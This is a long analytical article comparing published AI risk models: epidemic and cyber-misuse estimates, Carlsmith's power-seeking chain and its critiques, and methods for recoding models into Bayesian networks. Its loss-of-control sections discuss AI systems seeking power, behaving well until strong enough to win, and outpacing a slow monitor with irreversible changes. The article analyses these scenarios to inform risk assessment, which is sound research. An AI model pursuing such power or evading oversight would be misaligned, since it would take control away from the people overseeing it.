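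Medians can also mislead because each may come from a different person. Among the six subject-matter experts who reviewed the report, the median annual chance tripled with AI, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but median expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. These four numbers need not reflect any one expert's view.

Righetti also considers AI systems that help identify more dangerous viruses. The annual chance of an epidemic then rises only slightly, from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 because he assumes that the average epidemic would kill four times as many people. A regulator who looked only at the probability would underestimate the added risk.

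### A survey as a risk model

Williams and colleagues asked experts and 22 generalist forecasters to directly estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then gave new estimates for thirteen scenarios, each with AI systems having reached a particular capability by early 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 59% of the experts had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates.

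One of the capabilities that raised the median expert's estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% was matching the best of five teams of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

An analyst can treat these answers as a risk model because they map each capability scenario to a probability. Drawn as a Bayesian network, the survey would have one arrow from the AI capability to the epidemic, with no nodes in between. Other risk models can use the same scenarios and give a probability for the same outcome, which is enough for a comparison. Analysts can add safeguards as further conditions in the question, as the survey did with DNA screening and protection against jailbreaks.

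The survey didn't record how experts thought AI would raise the risk, so we can't predict from its data how their estimates would change under a safeguard it left out. Suppose two experts both estimate that AI would raise the risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. The first thinks AI would enable novices to carry out attacks, adding 1.2 percentage points, but would not make skilled attackers more dangerous. The second thinks novices would still fail, but skilled attackers would become five times as dangerous. If AI companies gave detailed help with biology only to verified scientists, the first expert's estimate might fall almost to 0.3%, while the second's might barely change, since many skilled attackers would pass the check.

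The experts' 0.3% forecast for 2028 already accounts for any dangerous AI capabilities that might exist by then, so it isn't strictly a baseline either. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will pass the virology test in time, and puts the risk at 1.5% if it does. For her overall forecast to be 0.3%, she must put the risk without that capability at about 0.17%. She therefore thinks the capability would make the risk about nine times higher, although her two survey answers, 1.5% and 0.3%, differ only by a factor of five.

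The condition in a forecast can also be evidence of other developments. If AI systems match top virologists by early 2026, AI has probably been improving quickly, so an expert may raise her forecast partly because she expects other dangerous capabilities to follow by 2028. In that case, the increase to 1.5% overstates the effect of the tested capability, and blocking that capability would prevent less harm than the survey seems to imply.

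Still, experts who are asked for the final number can allow for things that a formula leaves out, such as governments cracking down after a first attack, or one attack inspiring others. With a formula, everyone has to use the organiser's view of what matters, and if the formula omits something important, careful estimates of its parameters won't make up for it. On the other hand, experts are more likely to interpret narrow questions about individual parameters in the same way, and their answers show where they disagree.

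Nobody seems to have tested whether a formula or an overall judgement is more accurate for AI misuse. Righetti's reviewers filled in the formula's parameters, saw the result, and could then replace it with an overall judgement. Several changed it somewhat, but as a group they stayed close to the formula's result. This is weak evidence that the formula captures what they believed, because they might have answered differently if they hadn't seen its result first.

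### Nine risk models of cyber attacks

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, uses the most detailed structure of the four. It set out a method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and applied it in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The six steps are:

1. Choose scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.
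2. Split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these factors for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of what AI systems can do, such as scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how each factor would change as AI systems reach higher scores.
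6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

The outcome measure is economic damage in dollars per year. The nine scenarios range from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by states, and include data theft, ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure. Two pairs of scenarios differ mainly in the size of the target, so the team can see whether AI helps attackers attack larger organisations.

SaferAI included only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the increase in risk in seven of the nine doesn't mean that AI worsens the same share of all cyber attacks. It may be more surprising that the best AI systems of late 2025 did not raise the estimated risk in the other two.

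To estimate an attack's chance of success, SaferAI used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving around inside it. For each scenario, it kept only the tactics the attack requires. Experts estimated each tactic's chance of success, assuming the previous one had succeeded, and the risk model multiplies those chances together.

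The most original part of SaferAI's work is the link between benchmarks and risk. SaferAI used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 tasks of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. SaferAI picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. For each factor, the experts considered AI systems that could solve the tasks up to a given difficulty.

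Suppose experts put an attacker's chance of getting into a network at 20% without AI, 25% with an AI system that can solve the second-easiest task, and 40% with one that can solve the hardest. When a company releases a new AI system, an analyst can test it on the tasks and look up the corresponding value without asking the experts again. Small increases also compound. If AI raises the number of attackers by 20%, the attempts per attacker by 30%, the chance of success by 50%, and the damage per successful attack by 10%, total risk rises to nearly 2.6 times its baseline.

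This design partly addresses the problem of linked parameters. Each success rate depends on a benchmark score, so a more capable AI system tends to raise the chance of success at several steps together. The simulation also draws all its values from one expert at a time, which avoids mixing a pessimist's numbers with an optimist's. Mixing them would hide how bad or good the result could be if either expert is right.

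Two other assumptions limit the use of SaferAI's risk models for studying interventions. SaferAI assumes that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they use a modified system that anyone can download. A policymaker who wants to test a safeguard on an AI system would therefore first have to add a parameter for how many attackers it stops. SaferAI also assumes that defences stay the same as AI improves.

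SaferAI warned against basing decisions on its exact numbers, but published them because experts need specific figures to find out exactly where they disagree. This reasoning seems right, although people who repeat a number often leave out the warning.

### AI systems in place of experts

Human experts estimated the effects of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each answered about 50 questions with a best guess, a low and a high value, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts discussed their answers in an online workshop and then estimated again. A study like this takes weeks or months for a single scenario.

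The questions were hard to answer consistently. One expert gave a value for an AI-assisted attack that was a third of the baseline, which suggests they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities.

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI simulated experts by writing descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and having Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each of them. SaferAI prompted the model to break the benchmark task into steps, judge how hard they are, make a first estimate of the effect on the attack, consider the range of uncertainty, and give a final answer, in that order. A human expert then checked that all the resulting values were plausible.

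SaferAI also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts. Their probability estimates were close to the human ones, within 6% on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps multiply, so if two parameters are each 70% too low, the total is too low by a factor of eleven. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

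The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. One AI system produced all five sets of answers and probably brought the same blind spots to each, so the closer agreement doesn't show greater certainty. The prompt also stated that an AI system able to solve a hard task could solve all the easier ones, which means the estimated effect of AI on an attack should never fall as the tasks get harder, but some of the simulated experts' estimates did.

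The comparison measures how closely the simulated experts match nine human experts, whose own accuracy is unknown. If the humans overestimated the number of attackers, the simulated experts' lower estimates might be more accurate. The results for eight scenarios would probably have been higher if humans had supplied the inputs. The simulated experts were tested on only one scenario, which is little evidence of how they perform on espionage or sabotage.

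Using an AI system to supply a risk model's inputs could fill in missing parameters with little effort and let teams rerun the model many times. It could also create false agreement between the models being compared. If three teams used the same AI system, their results might converge without any new evidence.

### A Bayesian network for cyber thresholds

The fourth risk model comes from Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* examines how to tell when an AI system has raised cyber risk from tolerable to intolerable. They reviewed the thresholds in AI companies' safety policies and found that most describe what an AI system can do. Amazon's, for example, concerns AI that gives a moderately skilled person substantial help in finding and exploiting valuable new vulnerabilities, but doesn't state how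 much harm would follow. Meta starts from outcomes instead, such as widespread losses from automated scams.

Jackson and colleagues object that many thresholds rest on benchmark scores or narrow scenarios and are only weakly tied to evidence. They propose representing the risk as a Bayesian network, with the probabilities for its nodes drawn from benchmarks, red-teaming (in which testers try to make an AI system cause harm) and other evaluations.

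SaferAI also writes its risk models as Bayesian networks, so the two projects are more similar than their descriptions suggest. SaferAI mainly uses its networks to calculate the total risk for a given benchmark score, while the Berkeley network is meant to combine different kinds of evidence about whether the risk has become too high.

For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a new AI system can run convincing phishing campaigns on a large scale. The chance that annual phishing losses will exceed a limit set by the regulator is 30% if the system can do this and 10% if it can't. The overall chance of exceeding the limit is therefore 20%.

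Testers then run a red-teaming exercise. It gives a positive result 80% of the time if the AI system has the ability, and 20% of the time if it doesn't. After a positive result, the chance that the system has the ability rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance of exceeding the limit rises to 26%.

Evidence about outcomes can also change the estimates of their causes. If losses exceed the limit that year, the chance that the AI system has the ability rises further, to about 92%. SaferAI's networks can't do every calculation of this sort. They give the chance that a whole attack succeeds but not, for example, the chance that one tactic worked if a later one did.

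The white paper illustrates the approach with a case study of phishing. It covers how AI affects the realism of messages, the choice and study of victims, and the automation, number and reach of attacks. It also covers AI tools that defend against phishing.

Jackson and colleagues do not propose a single threshold, and a network couldn't supply one. In the invented example, the network would calculate the 26%, but someone would still have to decide whether that is too high. The inputs are also a weak point, because test results don't measure how much more often real employees would fall for a message. Somebody must estimate that, as SaferAI's experts had to.

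Phishers and the companies that filter their messages also keep adapting to each other. A modeller can represent this without loops by repeating the network for each month or year, with arrows from one period to the next, but each repetition requires more probabilities. Phishing is usually only the first stage of a serious attack, so a model that stops there can help set a limit on fraud but would need many more nodes to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

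### Where safeguards would fit

Each of these risk models would represent the policymaker's choice between DNA screening and jailbreak protection differently. In Righetti's, screening lowers operational success, while jailbreak protection would move laboratory success, and perhaps radicalisation, back towards its value without AI. In the survey, someone would have to ask the experts about each safeguard separately. Neither cyber risk model can represent DNA screening. Both can represent jailbreak protection, though SaferAI's can only after someone relaxes its assumption that attackers have full access.

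| Risk model | Scope | Outcome measure | Structure | Source of inputs | Where interventions enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI report | Epidemics caused by up to five people acting alone | Annual chance of an epidemic with over 10,000 deaths; expected deaths a year | Product of six parameters for three types of people | Statistics, historical comparisons, a survey, interviews and the author's judgement | Any of the six parameters |
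| Forecasting survey | Any human-caused epidemic in 2028 | Chance of more than 100,000 deaths | None visible between AI capability and outcome | 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters | Only as extra conditions in the questions |
| SaferAI | Nine types of cyber attack | Economic damage a year | Four factors, with success split into tactics, in a Bayesian network | Incident data for the baseline; nine human experts for one scenario and simulated experts for the rest | The four factors or single tactics; limits on access to AI need a new parameter |
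| Berkeley white paper | AI-enabled cyber threats, with phishing as the case study | A risk estimate to compare with a threshold | Bayesian network | Benchmarks, red-teaming, other evaluations and evidence about threats | Nodes for attackers' abilities or for defences |

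## Published models of loss of control

Misuse models cover people who cause harm with help from AI systems, while loss-of-control models cover AI systems that act against people's wishes and that nobody can correct. Loss-of-control models are harder to compare, partly because no such catastrophe has happened. Righetti could start from terrorist plots and SaferAI from records of cyber attacks, but loss-of-control researchers have no past rate to start from.

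Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that some researchers reserve the term "loss of control" for a permanent loss of human oversight, while others include temporary departures from intended behaviour. These definitions lead to very different probabilities, because temporary failures could be common and a permanent one can happen only once. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both require developers to assess the risk, but neither defines it fully enough for consistent oversight.

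Most of the numerical estimates concern "existential catastrophe", meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. Extinction and, on most views, permanent disempowerment would qualify. In permanent disempowerment, people survive but have lost control of their future to AI systems. These estimates have no death toll to compare with Righetti's.

### Carlsmith's six premises

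Much of the later work starts from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Power helps with almost any goal, so an APS system whose goals differ from the ones its developers intended may try to gain and keep power.

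Carlsmith divides the path to catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. The table also has the values that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave in Soares (2021), *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 85% |
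| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 100% |
| APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 95% |
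| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5.1% | 69% |

In Carlsmith's column the running total is 52% after two premises, 21% after three, 14% after four and 5.4% after five. He gives only 40% to the premise about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) because developers need systems that behave acceptably in the situations they meet, not perfectly aligned ones, and testing, training and limits on what the systems can do might be enough. He also gives 40% to disempowerment, because a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of losing control of the world.

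He asks readers to hold these numbers "very lightly". When he entered low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new values for the premises. Faster progress in AI can't fully explain the increase, because his other five values would give only 7.9% even if APS systems were certain to be affordable by 2070. He had told Soares that he was thinking of revising the disempowerment premise, and doubling its probability to 80% would bring the total to about 10%. These figures are now more than four years old, and Carlsmith invited readers with different forecasts to substitute their own.

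### Does a chain of premises understate the risk?

Soares thought Carlsmith's 5% was much too low, and he objected partly to the method. Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will assign each premise a probability near 50%. An argument with n premises then gets a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ regardless of its subject, or about 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Soares worried that Carlsmith's answer came mostly from this habit, known as the multi-stage fallacy.

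The method can go wrong in two ways. If the premises share a cause, learning that the early ones are true should make the later ones much more likely, and forecasters can easily raise their estimates too little. A chain of premises also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For example, a company might release a dangerous AI system by accident, even though nobody thought it attractive to deploy.

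Carlsmith had acknowledged both problems and called his estimate a lower bound. He had also written a three-premise version, which again gave about 5%, but it isn't an independent check because he chose its numbers to be consistent with the first estimate.

In reply to Soares, Carlsmith argued that some events require several separate things to happen, and that merging the premises can hide this. He also thought that almost any AI takeover scenario includes a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of humanity, and he doubted that routes outside his premises accounted for close to half of the total risk. If he is right, adding those routes would less than double his estimate.

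Soares also objected to modelling catastrophe as requiring six things to go wrong, because this implies that any one of them going right is enough for survival. He sketched the reverse argument, in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers approach it seriously and competently. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that people might well survive without all three. Soares later published a longer list of things that must go right and put the chance of ruin above 90%, although he conceded that the items are correlated because they all depend on how competent humanity is.

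An invented example shows how much a shared cause can matter. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI. In a careful world, the chance of trillion-dollar damage is 40%, and the chance that it grows into disempowerment is 10%. In a careless world, the chances are 90% and 70%. The averages are 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's values, and multiplying them gives 26%. But the true chance of both is 33.5%, because the damage happens mostly in careless worlds, where it is also more likely to grow into disempowerment. With Carlsmith's other values unchanged, an analyst who multiplied the averages would report a 5.1% chance of catastrophe instead of 6.6%.

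That error is real but small compared with the gap between 5% and 69%, most of which comes from disagreement about the world. Replacing only Carlsmith's values for alignment difficulty and disempowerment with Soares's raises the result more than fivefold. Soares expects AI systems to pass quickly through the stage at which they could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone. He also expects governments to waste any warning they get, as he thinks they did with COVID-19. Carlsmith found the COVID-19 example fairly compelling but pointed to the strong public reaction to the accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters.

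### An interactive version

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) began with a conceptual map of how disputed claims about advanced AI depend on one another. In 2023 its members turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive risk model with Analytica, a program that displays calculations as diagrams of nodes and arrows. The model contains about 150 objects, but its opening page has a slider for each of the argument's six premises. Moving a slider or typing in a number immediately updates the probability of catastrophe. For example, raising Carlsmith's value for alignment difficulty from 40% to 60% increases that probability from 5.1% to 7.7%.

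Users can also load the answers of AI safety researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. The median reviewer's answers imply a 9.15% chance of catastrophe, but individual results vary enormously. A few reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept the six-part structure. The questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked for rough probabilities on "imprecisely operationalized claims", so some reviewers may have disagreed because they read the premises differently.

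The program represents this disagreement by fitting a probability distribution to the reviewers' answers on each premise and running a Monte Carlo simulation. As the inputs vary more, the median falls from Carlsmith's 5% to about 0.75%, which is easy to misread as showing that greater uncertainty makes the world safer.

A smaller example shows why extra uncertainty about the premises doesn't lower the risk. Suppose an analyst thinks each of two premises is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The product is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, all equally likely. The median is 9%, which makes catastrophe seem less likely, but the average is 25%, the same as if both premises were 50%. The average is the figure to use for a decision. The MTAIR team explains this and adds that the illusion reverses if the premises are conditions for survival, in which case more uncertainty seems to make catastrophe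 more likely.

The program draws the six values independently, although the team accepts that they are probably related. People who are pessimistic about one of Carlsmith's premises are often pessimistic about the others too. If the values tend to rise and fall together, drawing them independently makes the average too low, as with the two steps of the grid attack. The independent draws may help explain why one of the team's charts implies that half of experts would put the risk below 1%, when the median among the reviewers was 9.15%.

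The MTAIR team also let users weigh Carlsmith's argument against broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe or of revolutionary technology came true. This allows for the possibility that the whole argument is wrong in a way nobody has noticed, but users must choose the weights with little evidence.

Research fellows who discussed the risk model at a workshop had trouble with several parts of it. The trillion-dollar premise fitted some takeovers badly, because AI systems might gain power entirely legally as people delegate more and more to them, or use manipulation and economic pressure in a quiet coup. It was also unclear whether defence spending should count towards the trillion dollars. Carlsmith could answer that a takeover would do that much damage anyway, but the damage might then come during the takeover instead of before it, and an emergency plan for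 shutting down AI systems after a disaster would come too late.

The fellows also noticed that the alignment premise can be true even if some developers build well-behaved APS systems, which might help defend against the misaligned ones. Estimating the later premises therefore means averaging over very different scenarios. Several fellows wanted to split the alignment premise into one about how hard it is to build an aligned system and another about how likely someone is to build a misaligned one.

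### A Bayesian network of means, motive and opportunity

A 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum replaced Carlsmith's chain with a Bayesian network. Its author, a specialist in reasoning under uncertainty but not in AI, organised the network like a murder case. To cause an existential catastrophe, an AI system needs a motive (misaligned goals), means (enough power) and opportunity (a way around human control). Someone also has to build the system, and people usually need an incentive to deploy it.

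The network has eleven nodes, and several affect more than one other. For example, developers who understand the setting in which they use an AI system are less likely to give it misaligned goals and less likely to let it escape control. The author set values for each year, drew 10,000 samples per year to represent uncertainty, and estimated the risk at 1.7% by 2070 and 6.5% by 2100.

The network is more detailed than Carlsmith's chain, but that doesn't make its estimate more reliable. The network's author gives a 65% chance that the necessary computing power will be affordable by 2070 and, separately, a 65% chance that someone will have a workable design. Carlsmith's 65% already covered whether APS systems would be both possible and affordable. Treating the two as independent reduces the chance of having both to 42%, so the extra node lowers the final estimate in the way Soares warned about.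 Using the 65% only once would raise the 2070 estimate from 1.7% to about 2.6%.

The final risk estimate is also proportional to the chance that the world's systems are vulnerable enough for an AI system to cause a catastrophe through them. The author puts this chance at 20% by 2070 and recommends more research on it.

However, the network can represent interventions that have no clear place in Carlsmith's chain. One node is the chance that developers fail to recognise an AI system's dangerous features, which the author puts at 50% by 2070. If better inspection tools reduced that chance to zero, risk would fall from about 1.6% to 0.2%, according to a hand calculation with the central values. Nearly all of that fall depends on a guess that there is only a 1% chance of an incentive to deploy an AI system that developers know is misaligned and beyond their control. Carlsmith is less optimistic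 and expects the least responsible developers to deploy such systems despite the risk, putting pressure on the others to follow.

### A catalogue of threat models

All these estimates concern AI systems that seek power. There may be other routes to an existential catastrophe, including rapid social or technological change in which no AI system is trying to take over. People studying the same route also divide it up differently. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) follows Carlsmith closely but adds the precondition that some AI systems know what they are and can tell training from deployment.

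*Solving the Right Problem*, a systematic review under way by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, aims to collect threat models of existential AI risk and identify how researchers have classified them. A threat model here is a description of the causes and pathways that could lead to an existential catastrophe, with or without probabilities.

The team published its protocol in advance, including its rules for selecting documents. It searched academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website where many AI safety researchers publish, and asked experts to suggest anything it had missed, including books and blog posts. A document must propose or substantially develop a threat model or a way of classifying threat models. The team excludes documents that only cite other people's threat models.

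In May 2026 the project's page listed candidate documents that the team had not finished checking, and reported no findings. The review is the first stage of a longer project that aims for agreement among researchers. A finished catalogue could show which routes the numerical estimates leave out, but not how likely any of them is, because many documents may repeat the same idea. The review also excludes papers that discuss safeguards but take the threat for granted, so a policymaker would still have to work out how each safeguard affects each route.

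### Modelling feedback instead of a chain

Carlsmith describes at length how people might respond to early failures, for instance by recalling products, passing laws or signing international agreements. He also explains how the response could fail. AI capabilities might improve too quickly, safer AI systems might cost more than their competitors, or misaligned systems might behave well until they were strong enough to win. His calculation, however, combines much of this into a single estimate, the 40% for disempowerment.

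In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith argues that classic accounts of the risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and in many ways. If takeover is difficult, whether an AI system tries depends on its chances of success, which depend on human defences. A fixed probability for each premise can't represent this dependence.

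Carlucci and colleagues go further, arguing that putting numbers on each step doesn't work at all for loss of control. Researchers have no agreed list of steps and no past catastrophes to count, and tests of how AI systems are inclined to behave are too immature to supply the inputs. One of the four authors works at SaferAI, which used the step-by-step method for its cyber risk models.

They borrow three methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where accidents can happen even though no single part has failed. They apply them to a generic AI company whose coding agents can change its own software:

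- **STECA** (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) looks for gaps in a plan of who controls what. Published safety policies and laws yielded about 50 items. For example, they named someone who could widen an AI system's deployment but nobody who could narrow it.
- **STPA** (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) looks for ways in which a control could be missing, wrong or too late. One hazard is that safeguards no longer match what the AI system can do.
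- **FRAM** (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) looks for ways in which ordinary variation in daily work can gradually weaken safeguards.

A chain of probabilities can miss the effect of delay. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of harmful changes to a company's software but takes 30 minutes to alert anyone. It looks like an excellent safeguard in the chain, but if an AI agent can make an irreversible change in ten minutes, the alert will come too late to stop it. Safeguards can also weaken because they seem to work. After months of approving harmless code, human reviewers may check less carefully, which makes the next dangerous change more likely to get through.

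These methods don't produce a probability, so they can't show which of two safeguards would prevent more harm. Carlucci and colleagues also say that different analysts would plausibly find different hazards in the same documents. They worked from public material, so a company may have someone with the authority to restrict deployment without having disclosed it. Their analysis covers only the company itself, so it doesn't explain how an internal failure would become a catastrophe for everyone else. The methods seem most useful for deciding what a numerical risk model should include, such as how long it takes to detect a problem and who can act on it.

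### Missing pieces

Unlike the misuse models, these estimates have no separate baseline. Righetti asks how much AI adds to a risk that already exists, whereas a world without APS systems has no risk of an APS takeover, so all of the estimated risk is due to AI. These estimates also don't count opportunities. SaferAI's risk models include the number of attackers and attempts, but Carlsmith's premises cover every AI system in the world up to 2070. If companies deployed twice as many systems, his estimate would change only if someone revised a probability by hand.

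Carlsmith's six-premise argument excludes harm short of an existential catastrophe. In his replies to Soares, he imagines a rogue AI system that kills 50 million people before governments bring it under control. This counts as a good outcome in the argument because humanity keeps its power, but it would be far worse than anything in the central range of Righetti's risk model.

Carlsmith also deliberately does not address which interventions would reduce the risk. The policymaker choosing between DNA screening and protection against jailbreaks would have to decide where each fits in the model. Screening might make disempowerment slightly less likely, since biological weapons are one way Carlsmith thinks an AI system could seize power. Protection against jailbreaks stops people from misusing an AI system but would do little about a system that seeks power without being asked.

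## Recoding different models in one framework

The organisers of the epidemic and cancer comparisons could ask the original teams to run their own models. A team comparing AI risk models can't always do that, because some exist only as a formula in a report or a set of survey answers. It would have to recode these, rewriting each one in a common form without changing its results. Many, including Righetti's and Carlsmith's, are small enough to make this practical.

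Nobody seems to have published a procedure for recoding AI risk models. A sensible one, borrowed partly from people who compare simulations, has six steps:

1. Extract every variable, its value, and every dependency the authors state.
2. Draw the causal graph, with an arrow for each dependency.
3. Mark what the authors left implicit.
4. Write the graph and its numbers in a common language, such as a Bayesian network.
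5. Reproduce the published result.
6. Only then change anything.

Reproducing a model's original result before changing the model makes mistakes easier to trace. Suppose an analyst recodes Righetti's model, raises his death threshold from 10,000 to 100,000 to match the expert survey, and gets 0.4% a year instead of about 1%. Unless she reproduced the 1% first, she can't tell whether the new threshold or a copying error caused the drop.

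The third step takes the most judgement. Righetti expects more people without doctorates to try once AI improves their chances, but in his formula the number of attempts doesn't depend on the chance of success. If DNA screening halved everyone's operational success, the formula's AI-assisted risk would fall from 1.14% to 0.57% a year. His reasoning suggests that screening would also discourage some people from trying. If attempts fell back to their level without AI, the risk would fall further, to 0.34%. The analyst should keep the formula as published and record the missing arrow from success to attempts as an option, so that readers can tell Righetti's assumptions from the analyst's.

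Jackson and colleagues suggest that modellers record the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for those assumptions, and their confidence in them. The main purpose is to help modellers spot assumptions that new information has overturned. Anyone recoding a risk model would have to produce much of this record anyway.

### Reproducing the published result

Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996), in *Aligning Simulation Models*, tested whether one simulation of how culture spreads could reproduce the results of another. Axelrod's simulation has a square grid of villages, each with a few cultural attributes, such as dress or language. Villages copy attributes from their neighbours, and the more they already have in common, the more likely they are to copy. The run ends when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different, and the main result is the number of separate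 cultural regions left.

Epstein and Axtell's simulation, Sugarscape, is much more complicated than Axelrod's. Its inhabitants move, eat, trade, fight, have children and pass on culture. To align the two, the team switched off everything except culture, put one inhabitant on every square, and replaced Sugarscape's rule for copying culture with Axelrod's.

They then compared the two simulations at twelve settings and found statistically indistinguishable results at eleven. On a 20 by 20 grid, however, Axelrod's simulation left an average of 16.25 regions and Sugarscape left 9.23. The likely cause was a difference that the team had noticed but thought too small to matter. Axelrod's simulation picks a village at random each time, so one village may act several times before another acts at all, whereas Sugarscape gives every village one turn before starting again. When the team switched Sugarscape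 to Axelrod's method, all the results matched.

Axtell and colleagues distinguish three grades of equivalence:

- **Numerical identity:** both versions give exactly the same numbers.
- **Distributional equivalence:** their results vary from run to run, but statistical tests can't tell the two sets apart.
- **Relational equivalence:** the numbers differ, but both versions show the same relationships, such as one quantity rising as another falls.

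Even before the correction, Sugarscape had reproduced Axelrod's most surprising finding, that the number of regions rises and then falls as the grid grows, so the two models were relationally equivalent.

Anyone recoding an AI risk model can choose the grade of equivalence that suits it. Carlsmith's calculation is a single multiplication, so a recoded version should give exactly 5.1%. Righetti and SaferAI used Monte Carlo simulation, so their recoded versions should match the published ranges as well as the central estimates. Relational equivalence might be enough for ranking safeguards, if the original publication includes a ranking to check against. Axtell and colleagues also point out that differences are harder to detect with fewer runs, which makes it easier for a recoded model to pass the test. It would be better to decide in advance how large a difference would matter.

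The reproduction test can also settle some ambiguities. Righetti gives three conflicting values for the operational success of people without doctorates: 26%, 33% and 50%. These produce AI-assisted annual risks of about 1.1%, 1.4% and 2.0%, respectively. His published simulation result is 1.05%, so he almost certainly used 26%.

Other ambiguities can only be resolved by talking to the people who built the model. Axelrod's simulation is simple enough to describe in a few paragraphs, yet the two teams still had to meet to resolve questions about it. Two months later, Axtell noticed that Sugarscape had been changing the neighbour's culture when it should have changed the active village's. The whole exercise took Axelrod about 23 hours and Axtell about 37.

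A recoded model can reproduce the original's final result even if its structure is wrong. Carlsmith's six probabilities, for example, multiply to 5.1% regardless of their order or the arrows drawn between them. Analysts should therefore also reproduce intermediate results and results at several settings, as Axtell and colleagues did.

### Turning chains, trees and surveys into Bayesian networks

An event chain is the easiest structure to convert. Each step becomes a node, with an arrow from the step before. In the invented attack on the power grid, the attacker has a 20% chance of getting in. An attacker who gets in has a 20% chance of reaching the controls, and one who doesn't has no chance. The network therefore gives the same 4% as the chain.

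When the analyst converts a fault tree to a network, each gate becomes a node whose probabilities are all zero or one. Under team C's OR gate, the attacker gets in if either phishing or the software flaw works, which again gives 44%. The network can also express things that the tree can't. If a guard stops one in ten intruders at the door, the analyst can change the ones to 0.9. If careless staff make both routes easier, she can add carelessness as a shared cause.

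A conditional survey converts into an arrow from an AI capability to the outcome, with the experts' answers as the probabilities. Williams and colleagues asked about thirteen capability scenarios, one at a time. A single epidemic node with thirteen incoming arrows would need 8,192 probabilities, one for each combination of scenarios, and the survey provides only a few of them. An analyst who doesn't want to invent the rest should build thirteen small networks, with a separate set for each expert because medians can mix the views of different people. The published estimate of 0.4% covers DNA screening and jailbreak protection together, so the entries for each safeguard alone have to stay empty.

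Converting a model to a network loses some information. The network can represent feedback between attackers and defenders only if the analyst repeats it for each period. It shows the order of steps but not their timing, so a delay, such as a late alert, needs its own node.

Recoding also can't restore the reasoning that the survey left out. An analyst could add steps between the capability and the epidemic and choose values that reproduce the experts' 1.5%, but many combinations of steps and values would do so. The recoded version would pass the reproduction test, but its predictions about safeguards would reflect the analyst's assumptions rather than the experts' reasoning.

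### A minimal shared schema

A shared schema is a fixed set of fields for describing every risk model. The smallest useful schema probably has six: who acts, what the AI system can do, how many attempts occur, how often they succeed, how much harm follows, and what safeguards are in place. The table shows how three of the published models would be described using these fields.

| Slot | Righetti | SaferAI | Carlsmith |
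|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Up to five people, in three education groups | Hobbyists to states, depending on the scenario | The AI systems themselves |
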